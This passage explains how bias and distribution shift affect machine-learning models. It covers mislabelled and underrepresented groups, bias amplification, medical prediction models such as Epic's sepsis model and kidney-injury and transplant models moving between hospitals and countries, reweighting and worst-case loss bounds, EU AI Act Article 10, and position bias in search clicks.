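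The table shows the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, which is listed second. A "positive" is a favourable outcome such as a high income or, for the medical images, a condition that needs attention. The AUC measures how well a separate model could identify the group from the other inputs. The results come from logistic regression, except those for the two image datasets, which come from neural networks.

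| Prediction and groups | AUC for identifying the group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease (NIH): men, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income: married, unmarried | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime rate: White, other | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income: men, women | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
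| Skin condition: lighter, darker skin | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Credit risk: over 25, 25 or under | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending: White, Black | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment: White, other | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight pairs, the chest X-rays and the comparison of men's and women's incomes. Even for incomes, removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09, and it reached 0.21 only when all of them were removed. Removing unmarried people narrowed the gap. Flipping all of a group's positive labels significantly widened the gap in six pairs, and flipping only 20% did so in four.

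Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers put too much emphasis on underrepresentation in training data, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. If well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using them to test models before using them for training. Their conclusion is about gaps between groups, which can stay the same while both groups' results get worse. The earlier evidence on group shares also suggests that the effect of underrepresentation depends on how well the model can distinguish the groups.

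The damage from wrong labels depended strongly on how well the features revealed group membership. In the four pairs where the AUC for identifying the group exceeded 0.9, flipping all the positive labels widened the gap by 0.27 to 0.47. In the other four, the change ranged from −0.02 to 0.19. The wrong labels could do harm even when the gap changed little. In the employment, credit and reoffending data, the true positive rate also fell in the advantaged group, because the model could not confine what it had learned from the wrong labels to one group.

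The eight datasets differ in many ways besides how well their inputs reveal the group, so the researchers also varied this directly. In the employment data and the data on men's and women's incomes, they deleted inputs one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the group. As the group became harder to identify, flipped labels widened the gap less. This is better evidence than the comparison across datasets that group-revealing inputs cause part of the widening, although deleting an input can also remove information the model needs for its predictions.

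The researchers also report that adding a group with bad labels can be worse than leaving it out. A model trained only on men applies the same rule to women, which may work well enough, but adding women with wrong labels can lead it to learn a separate, worse rule for them. When the researchers compared the two approaches directly with 20% of positives flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs.

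But the evidence for this is weak. Only the result for unmarried people exceeded one standard deviation, and removing them had narrowed the gap even when the labels were intact. The exceptions were the chest X-rays and the reoffending data, for which the published figures are inconsistent. In the table above, the X-ray gap is 0.06 without women and 0.09 when they are included with some mislabelled, which favours leaving them out. The direct comparison, however, favours including them by 0.03.

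The researchers created all these label errors by flipping positive labels at random, whereas doctors probably miss mild or unusual cases more often than obvious ones. No real hospital misses every case in women, so the 20% experiment is more realistic than the one that produced a gap of 0.48. They also treat the original labels as correct, so the starting gap of 0.01 may be too low if the NIH labels already omit more disease in women than in men.

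### From 60% to 100%

In those experiments, the researchers introduced the skew themselves. Models can also enlarge a skew already in the data, which is called bias amplification. Suppose 60% of the training photographs of people cooking show women, and a new photograph of someone cooking gives no other clue to the person's sex. A model that always answers "woman" in such cases will be right 60% of the time. A model that answers "woman" at random 60% of the time would match the data but be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always answering "woman" is therefore the most accurate strategy, but it turns 60% in the data into 100% in the outputs.

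A model that reported a 60% probability of "woman" for every photograph would be calibrated and would not enlarge the skew. The skew grows when the model must give a single answer, because it picks the more likely one each time. If half of the photographs show the person's sex clearly and the other half give no clue, the model will answer "woman" for 60% of the first half and all of the second, which is 80% of the photographs.

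*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure bias amplification in models that predict several related things about an image. Its model predicted both the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. Women were doing the cooking in 67% of the training photographs that showed it, but in 84% of the model's predictions of cooking. By the arithmetic above, this would happen if about half of the photographs gave no usable clue to the person's sex.

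Across 212 activities, the skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, though it grew in only about 46% of them. The increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which at least 70% of the people were of one sex. The share of men among people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and among people "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%. A second model, which recognised 66 kinds of object, enlarged the skew by 3.6 points on average.

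Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions for all the test images together, aiming to keep each activity's ratio of men to women within 5 points of the training ratio. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing an answer does little harm to accuracy when the model gave the two options nearly equal probabilities. But the method assumes that the new images have the same ratios as the training images.

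Correcting amplification sometimes reduces accuracy. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) analysed two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread. If 75% of cases belong to one class and the class averages are only half a standard deviation apart, their formula implies that the most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of cases to the larger class. Any change that reduces this skew also reduces accuracy. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier doesn't amplify bias.

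They also found amplification that developers can avoid. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its loss. When data are scarce, this method can give too much weight to many weak clues that favour one class, even if the two classes are equally common. Removing such clues can reduce the skew without harming accuracy. In a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not, doing so removed 95% of the bias in the predictions.

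### When amplification occurs

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, inverted some images to create two groups, inverted and ordinary, which let them control the skew. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the images in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. Inversion was easier to recognise than the objects, so early in training the network relied on it and greatly amplified the skew. As training continued, the network learned more about the objects and the amplification declined.

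When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the objects defined the groups, early training reduced the skew instead. They then blended two pictures, one indicating the class and the other the group. The network amplified the skew mainly when the group picture was more visible. When the group picture was faint, the outputs were less skewed than the data.

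Very small and very large networks also amplified the skew more than those in between. Amplification was lower with very little training data, probably because the network then failed to learn the skew, and adding data beyond a certain point also reduced it. Hall and colleagues suggest considering amplification when choosing a model's size and training time, which requires developers to know the group of each example. All the groups in their experiments were artificial, and the tasks had only two classes.

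Longer training may also help a model learn what is distinctive about a small group. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) first trained an image model on the majority alone, then continued on data in which the minority made up 3%. The model needed an average of 469 more passes through the data to settle on a solution that took account of both groups, even though its parameters changed by only 0.6% overall. A developer who stops training when progress seems negligible could produce a model that has learned little from the minority.

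*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification differently, as a larger gap in error between groups under one shared model than under separate models for each group. In the simplified models the paper analyses, this can happen even when the groups are equally large. Stopping training early can reduce it, so longer training is not always better.

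### Do outputs mirror the data?

Changing a model's training labels or examples can change its outputs, but the outputs don't always match the proportions in the data. In the cooking example, even the most accurate model can turn a 60% majority into 100%. If the model's answers enter the next training set, the skew may grow again.

Evidence from language models suggests that the same text can produce different skews. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine small models, one for each pairing of three network designs (GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) with three text collections. One collection was mostly medical and scientific articles, and the other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, were general-purpose. Each model was trained on 89 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

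The researchers adapted exam questions about patients in pain, adding descriptions such as "Asian patient" or "female patient". They measured how each description changed the probability that a model would name particular pain medicines. For each group, they counted the medicines that became significantly more likely and subtracted the number that became significantly less likely.

The direction of the skew depended on the training text. For Black patients, models trained on medical text tended to make pain medicines more likely, while those trained on general text tended to make them less likely. For elderly patients, the medical models made opioids less likely, while the general ones tended to favour pain relief.

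The design of the network also mattered. For Middle Eastern or North African patients, the GPT-2 and Mistral models trained on FineWeb tended to make opioids less likely, whereas the Llama model trained on the same collection made them more likely. These patterns can't both reflect the same text. Maslenkova and colleagues don't report how often the collections associated each group with these medicines, so it's unclear which pattern was closer to the text. Their models had at most 179 million parameters, far fewer than commonly used models, and larger ones may behave differently.

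Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, compared a model with its training text. ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, predicts a missing word from the words around it. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and compared the probabilities of selected words with those for "White male". Soetan then checked whether each significant difference ran in the same direction as the word's frequency in notes about patients of that race.

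Of 32 significant findings, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the skew in the notes, as did 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, the word "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about White patients, but the model considered it less likely for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias came from the model rather than the notes, and calls this amplification. However, amplification usually means enlarging an existing skew, and in these findings the model reversed it.

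The 65.6% figure may also be unreliable. The tables are described as complete but list only 17 significant findings, not 32. Thirteen of the 17 contradict the word frequencies in the notes, but five of those 13 involve differences of less than 0.25 occurrences per 10,000 words. For example, "agitated" appeared 4.62 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.38 times in notes about White patients. The frequencies for Hispanic patients are all multiples of 4.17, and those for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76, which suggests that some are based on only one or two occurrences of a word.

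The comparison also leaves out some of the model's training text. ClinicalBERT's developers started with BERT, a general language model already trained on other text, so an association missing from the hospital notes could have come from that earlier text. A word's overall frequency in the notes also doesn't determine how likely it should be in a particular sentence. Soetan argues that balancing the training data is unlikely to be enough to remove these biases. That may be true, but testing it would require retraining the model on balanced notes and measuring the same words again.

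## When a model trained on one population is used on another

Developers usually test a new model on people from the same source as its training data. Hospitals then buy the model and use it on other people, for whom it may work worse even if every label was correct. Any difference between the distributions of the training data and the target population is called a distribution shift. A hospital's options for dealing with it depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

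### How populations can differ

For inputs x and outcome y, the probability of a given kind of patient can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model mostly on people in their seventies, and a clinic uses it on people in their thirties. A thirty-year-old with given symptoms has the same risk in both places, but the model learned from few such people, so its predictions for them may be poor. A similar problem arises when a group makes up a small share of a single dataset.

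In a shift of prevalence, or label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Many people at a chest clinic have tuberculosis because family doctors refer suspected cases there, whereas few people in a screening programme for the general public have it. The X-rays of people with tuberculosis look the same in both places, and so do those of healthy people.

The relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x), can change between populations in a way that prevalence doesn't explain, which is often called concept shift. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, while nurses at another take one from every patient on arrival. An order for the test helps predict sepsis at the first hospital but not at the second.

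Real populations tend to differ in several ways at once. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* compares five health systems with the one that supplied the training data for a kidney-injury model. Patients at three of the five were significantly older, and the mix of racial groups varied. Kidney injury overall was less common at all five, but moderate-to-severe injury was more common at three of them. One system also seemed to record ethnicity poorly, so the same input could mean something different there.

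### The same test at 20% and 2% prevalence

A change in prevalence alone can make a good test misleading. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). A specialist clinic and a screening programme each use it on 1,000 people.

| Per 1,000 people | Clinic, 20% ill | Screening, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill, with a positive result | 180 | 18 |
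| Healthy, with a positive result | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |

The test is equally good at recognising ill and healthy people in both places. Its AUC is also the same, because AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, however many there are of each. But a doctor who learned to trust positive results at the clinic would often be misled in the screening programme, where about five out of six positive results are wrong.

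Predicted risks go wrong in the same way. A model trained at the clinic would give everyone with a positive result a risk of 69%. If the screening programme knows its own prevalence, it can correct this without retraining the model, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new population / odds of illness in the old one)

After a positive result at the clinic, the odds of illness are 180 to 80, or 2.25. Before testing, the odds are 0.25 at the clinic and about 0.0204 in the population. The odds after a positive result in the population are therefore 2.25 × 0.0204/0.25, or about 0.184, which is a risk of 15.5%.

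This correction assumes that patients with the disease are similar in both places, and that patients without it are too. In hospitals that is often untrue, because patients without the disease may have others with similar symptoms. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. If only the prevalence had differed, its AUC would have stayed the same. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

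### Weighting old data to resemble a new population

If developers know how the target population differs, they can sometimes use their existing data to estimate how the model will perform there. Write p for probabilities in the population that supplied the training data and q for those in the target population. The expected loss in the target population is

R_Q = sum over all x and y of q(x, y) × loss(x, y)

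Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) doesn't change the total:

R_Q = sum over all x and y of p(x, y) × [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] × loss(x, y) = E_P[(q/p) × loss]

E_P means the average over the original population, and q/p is the same kind of weight that developers use to rebalance groups.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 65 and 20% are aged 65 to 85. The model is wrong for 5% of the younger group and 15% of the older group, so its overall error is 7%. In the target population, the two groups are the same size. Younger patients therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and older ones get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 15%, so the hospital should expect an error of 10% in the target population.

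When only the inputs have shifted, p(y | x) cancels and the weight is q(x)/p(x). Developers can estimate this weight from the new patients' inputs without waiting to learn who falls ill. When only the prevalence has shifted, the weight is q(y)/p(y). To adapt the clinic data to the screening programme, developers would give each ill person a weight of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, and each healthy person a weight of 0.98/0.80, or 1.225.

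As with surveys, weighting can't correct for types of patient missing from the data, because for them p is zero. Suppose a tenth of the target population is over 85 and the rest is split evenly between the two groups as before, but the hospital data include nobody over 85. Weighting still gives an estimated error of 10%. If the model is wrong about 40% of people over 85, the real error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. Types of patient who are rare in the data get very large weights, which make the estimate noisy.

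Weighting by inputs also fails if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. If the new hospital orders different tests and the model is wrong about 25% of its older patients, the real error in the evenly split population is 15%, but the weighted estimate is still 10%. In theory, weighting by the full ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) corrects this, but calculating that ratio requires the outcomes of patients in the target population. A developer who has those outcomes can test the model on those patients directly.

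### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is a common example of a medical model that performed worse than reported at a new hospital, but the population was not the only difference. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers there measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so doctors would have needed to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

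Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and left out predictions made after a doctor had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. The drop of 13 to 20 points therefore combines the effects of a new population, a new definition of sepsis, and a new rule about which predictions count.

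The sepsis model also performed poorly on average in other outside tests. TechTarget reports that a review by Northwell Health researchers found a mean AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, researchers have to use the same definition of sepsis at every hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues did this for 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They used Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage, and ignored predictions made after a patient had met that definition. The AUC of Epic's original model still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems. The study can't show how much of this difference came from the patients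 and how much from the way each hospital treats them and keeps its records.

The same study tested the second version, which Epic released in 2022. Each health system had adjusted that version to its own past records before using it.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
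|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. But Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The results leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how well an untuned copy would have worked.

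In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) instead kept the patients and predictions the same and changed the definition of sepsis. They trained the second version of the model on local records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters there. Its AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality.

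So the definition alone can change the result by 9 points. How researchers count predictions matters too. At Emory, the second version had an AUC of 0.90 when each hospital encounter counted once, but 0.76 when every 15-minute prediction counted separately and was scored on whether sepsis developed at any time during the stay. These effects are large enough that nobody can say how much of Michigan's original shortfall came from its patients.

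### Kidney transplants in three countries

A model's results in a new country are easier to interpret when the outcome it predicts is defined the same way in every country. In *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival*, Oomen, de Wall and colleagues (2025) studied a Dutch model that predicts how long a child's transplanted kidney will last. It uses only facts known before the operation, such as the ages of the child and the donor, whether the donor is alive, how well their tissue types match and which disease damaged the child's own kidneys. In every country, a transplant counted as failed if the child started dialysis or needed another transplant.

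The researchers fitted the model to 80% of 273 Dutch transplants from 2005 to 2021. Its AUC for ten-year survival was 0.77 on the remaining Dutch transplants, 0.63 on 356 German ones and 0.60 on 1,622 French ones.

The patients and donors differed considerably between countries. Living donors supplied 43% of the kidneys in the Netherlands, 34% in Germany and 19% in France. The median donor was 43 years old in the Netherlands, 35 in Germany and 16 in France. A model trained on data with few teenage donors might well make poor predictions about their kidneys.

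But the relation between inputs and outcome probably differed as well. Oomen and colleagues refitted the model to each country's own data, using the same inputs, and the AUC was 0.76 in France and 0.73 in Germany, so the inputs could predict the outcome there with different weights. They also fitted one international model to 2,475 transplants from every country, giving more weight to countries with fewer transplants, but it didn't work well across countries. Its AUC was only 0.61 at ten years, and it overestimated survival after the first year.

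Some of the apparent drop may be due to small samples. The Dutch result of 0.77 depends on about 12 failures, because the test set was a fifth of 273 transplants, or about 55, and 22% of Dutch transplants failed. The Dutch model was also trained on only about 220 transplants, and a model fitted to so few may be unreliable anywhere. The French comparison is the strongest evidence, because its refitted model was trained on about 1,300 transplants and tested on more than 300.

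### A kidney-injury model trained mostly on men

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. DeepMind had trained it on records of US veterans, 94% of whom were men. Because DeepMind had not released the model, Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, built a simpler version with data on 278,813 patients from 118 veterans' hospitals. Cao then tested it at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women.

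For kidney injury of any severity, the model's AUC was slightly higher at Michigan (0.85) than at the veterans' hospitals (0.82). But for injury of at least moderate severity (stage 2 or 3), it was lower at Michigan (0.66) than at the veterans' hospitals (0.77). The model also overestimated the risk of every stage at Michigan, especially for women. Neither problem can be seen from the AUC for injury of any severity.

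The model was a sum of 160 decision trees, each of which adjusted the prediction based on a series of yes-or-no questions. Cao added ten trees trained on Michigan's patients, which raised the AUC for stage 2 or worse at Michigan from 0.66 to 0.82. The table shows the results for stage 3, the most severe.

| Model and place of testing | AUC for women | AUC for men |
|---|---|---|
| Original, veterans' hospitals | 0.71 | 0.84 |
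| Original, Michigan | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Updated, Michigan | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Updated, veterans' hospitals | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The Michigan data did not improve the model's performance for women at the veterans' hospitals, which suggests that having few women to learn from was not the only reason it had done poorly on them. Cao also checked whether the women at the two places were different, by selecting Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model worked about as well for these women as for Michigan's women in general.

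The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* suggests, as an explanation, that the veterans' hospitals treat men and women differently. That would change the relation between inputs and outcome, but Cao didn't measure treatment directly. Also, only 94 women in the whole veterans' dataset developed stage 3 injury during their stay, and a fifth of the patients were in the test set, so the results for female veterans probably depend on about 20 women. The published 95% confidence interval for the original model, 0.65 to 0.77, assumes that repeated predictions for one patient are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

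Performance varied even among the veterans' hospitals, where the AUC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.62 to 0.99. Some of that variation must be due to chance at small hospitals, but even a hospital in the system that supplied the training data can't assume that the average result applies to it.

### Genetic risk scores

Genetic risk scores have the same problem, for a biological reason. A score adds up small contributions from many DNA variants, which researchers estimate by comparing large numbers of people with and without a disease. Many of these variants don't affect disease risk themselves but are markers that people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that does. These pairings differ between populations, so a marker that predicts a disease in Europeans may predict it poorly in non-Europeans.

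Most participants in the underlying studies have been of European ancestry. In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues reported that scores developed in Europeans were about half as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry, averaged over 17 traits in UK Biobank. In 2023, Yi Ding and colleagues reported that accuracy declines steadily as a person's genetic distance from the training data increases, even among people whom researchers usually treat as a single group, such as Europeans.

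### Models that transferred well

Some models keep their accuracy on a new population. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Across four sites and 205,005 encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

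That is much better than the original Epic model's results, but the comparison may overstate Sepsis Watch's advantage. Many people in an emergency department clearly don't have sepsis, and a model can easily rank them below those who do. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those the emergency department admitted to hospital. Sepsis Watch may still be the better model, but we would have to test both on the same patients to know.

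Some kidney-injury models have also worked well on new populations. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, trained a model at one centre and found similarly high discrimination at other hospitals, in a study of about 500,000 admissions. *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* reports a more demanding test, in which a model developed on patients at the Christie, an English cancer hospital, also did well on intensive-care patients in a US database, among whom kidney injury was far more common.

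Reviews suggest that it is hard to predict how well a model will perform on a new population. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found 47 studies of models for intensive care, only 14 of which tested a model on outside data. One model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 in one outside dataset and 0.68 in another, while another model's rose from 0.94 to 0.95.

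*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of 26 studies tested their models for preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, on outside data. In those six, the models caught 68% of cases on average. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the share a model might catch in a new setting, ran from 25% to 94%. A clinic that adopted such a model without testing it locally would have little idea whether it would miss most cases or very few.

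### Estimating the worst case in advance

Hospitals want to know how a model will perform before they use it, but they rarely have the data for a full weighting. A census, for example, may show how many people there are in each combination of age, income and education, but not their blood pressure or whether they later fell ill. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use such partial information to calculate an upper limit on a model's average loss in the target population.

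They start from the variables that affect whether a person's record enters the training data, such as income, education and disability. Call these U. For at least one of them, written Ũ, the developer must have individual records from the target population. For the remaining ones, U*, and all the other variables, averages and variances are enough. The limit depends on three assumptions:

- Among people with the same values of U, those in the training data and those outside it have the same distribution of inputs and outcomes.
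- Every type of person in the target population could also appear in the training data.
- The loss is never negative.

The limit is then

R_Q ≤ E_P[w × φ × loss]

where w is the usual weight for the variables the developer can see, and φ allows for the ones they can't:

w = p(Ũ) in the target population / p(Ũ) in the training data

φ = largest p(x, y | Ũ, u*) for any value u* / p(x, y | Ũ), both in the training data

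Calculating the exact weight requires p(x, y | Ũ) in the target population, which is unknown. But this probability is an average of the probabilities for the different values of U*, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. By the first assumption, those probabilities are the same in the training data as in the target population, so the developer can measure them in the training data and use the largest as an upper bound.

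Suppose the developer knows the target population's incomes but not how many people are disabled. In one income band, 20% of the hospital's patients are disabled. The model misses an illness in 20% of disabled patients and 2% of the others, and raises a false alarm for 3% of disabled patients and 8% of the others. For simplicity, assume each type of error comes from a single combination of inputs and outcome.

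The hospital's error rate in this band is 5.6% for missed illnesses plus 7% for false alarms, or 12.6%. In the target population it could be from 10%, if nobody is disabled, to 23%, if everybody is. The formula takes the higher rate for each type of error, so its upper limit is 20% + 8%, or 28%. This limit is safe, but it is higher than the error rate of any real population could be.

The developer also has to work out which variables belong in U*. Liu and colleagues do this by weighting the training data until its averages match the known averages of the target population, then keeping the variables that clearly affect the weights. In simulations, this method found most but not all of the right variables.

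The researchers tested the method on All of Us, a US research programme that combines health records with information on income, insurance and other circumstances. They treated 255,612 participants as the target population and simulated a biased selection from them, so that they could compare the limit with the true loss. The limit was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the next best method, which weights people by the fully observed variables alone. The limit was also usually close to the true loss, exceeding it by an average of 0.06 in log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

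The comparison with 82% is a little unfair, because the other methods try to estimate the loss itself, and a good estimate should be too low about half the time. An upper limit should almost never be too low. Liu and colleagues searched for prediction tasks in which the biased selection did substantial harm, so the results may differ for more ordinary tasks.

In a second test the selection was real. The training data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency patients at one Boston hospital, and the target population was again All of Us. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the researchers could measure the true loss in All of Us, and the limit came close to it, much closer than the other methods' estimates. For deaths in hospital they had no true value to compare with, but the method predicted that the model would do worse outside the hospital, which agrees with earlier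 studies of single-hospital models. All of Us consists of people who enrolled in a research programme, so it only approximates the US population.

The first assumption is the weakest point. It fails if two hospitals treat or test similar patients differently, as Cao suspects of the veterans' hospitals and as may have happened with the Dutch transplant model. Liu and colleagues provide checks for violations, but a developer who can't see the target population's outcomes can test the assumption only approximately. In simulations with small samples or very strong selection, the limit was sometimes too low. The limit also covers only the average loss for the whole target population, and Liu and colleagues recommend limits for separate groups as future work.

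### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where they intend the system to be used. A company that trained a model in Boston and wanted to sell it in Lisbon would therefore have to consider how Portuguese patients and hospitals differ from those in Boston.

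The Act doesn't set a number for "sufficiently representative", and data that meet the requirement may still produce a poor model. The researchers trained the international transplant model on data from the countries where they tested it, but the national models did better. Testing a model locally would reveal such a problem, whatever its cause.

Article 10 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

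## Why clicks are a distorted measure of relevance

A search engine's own users supply its training data, so it doesn't need data from another population. But users can click only on results they notice, and the engine decides where each result appears. Results high on the page tend to attract clicks because of their placement, whatever their relevance, an effect researchers call position bias.

### Clicks as labels

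A search engine ranks results by giving each one a score. Developers can train the scoring model on experts' ratings, but these are expensive, and outsiders can't rate the results when people search their own email. Experts also have to guess what each searcher wanted, since "Michael Jordan" could mean the basketball player or the statistician. Clicks cost almost nothing and reflect the searcher's own intention. Developers can therefore treat every displayed result as a training example, labelled 1 if the user clicked it and 0 if not.

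Ai, Bi and colleagues point out in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* that when a result gets no click, the searcher may have seen it and rejected it, or may never have seen it. The record is the same in both cases, just as a patient whom nobody examined looks the same in a database as a healthy one.

The standard way to separate the two is the examination model, also known as the position-based model. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, a software library for modelling clicks, write it for a result d at position k as

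P(click) = P(searcher examines position k) × P(searcher judges d relevant) = θ_k × γ_d

Searchers judge a result's relevance from its title and snippet, before opening the page. The model assumes that whether a searcher examines a result depends only on its position, that position doesn't affect the searcher's judgement of relevance, and that the other results make no difference.

The log records clicks, but not the probability that a searcher looks at a result or the probability that they would judge it relevant. Suppose 40% of searchers look at the second result and 45% would judge it relevant. If a searcher doesn't click on it, the chance that they saw it is (0.4 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.45), or 27%. Most of the zeros for this result therefore come from searchers who never saw it, and aren't evidence about its relevance.

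### Eye movements on results pages

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten questions. In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more. This alone doesn't show that position affects clicks, because Google's first result may usually have been better.

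In the second phase, the researchers changed the order of the results without telling the students. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives a fuller account. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see Google's original order, the same results with the top two swapped, or all the results (usually ten) in reverse. None of the students suspected anything.

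Reversing the results moved the average position of a click from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have moved to about 8.3 if the students had chosen the same results regardless of position, and stayed at 2.66 if they had followed position alone. Both relevance and position therefore affected their choices, but the average was much closer to what position alone would produce. The students also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and the average relevance rank of the results they clicked, as assigned by independent judges, worsened from 2.10 to 2.45.

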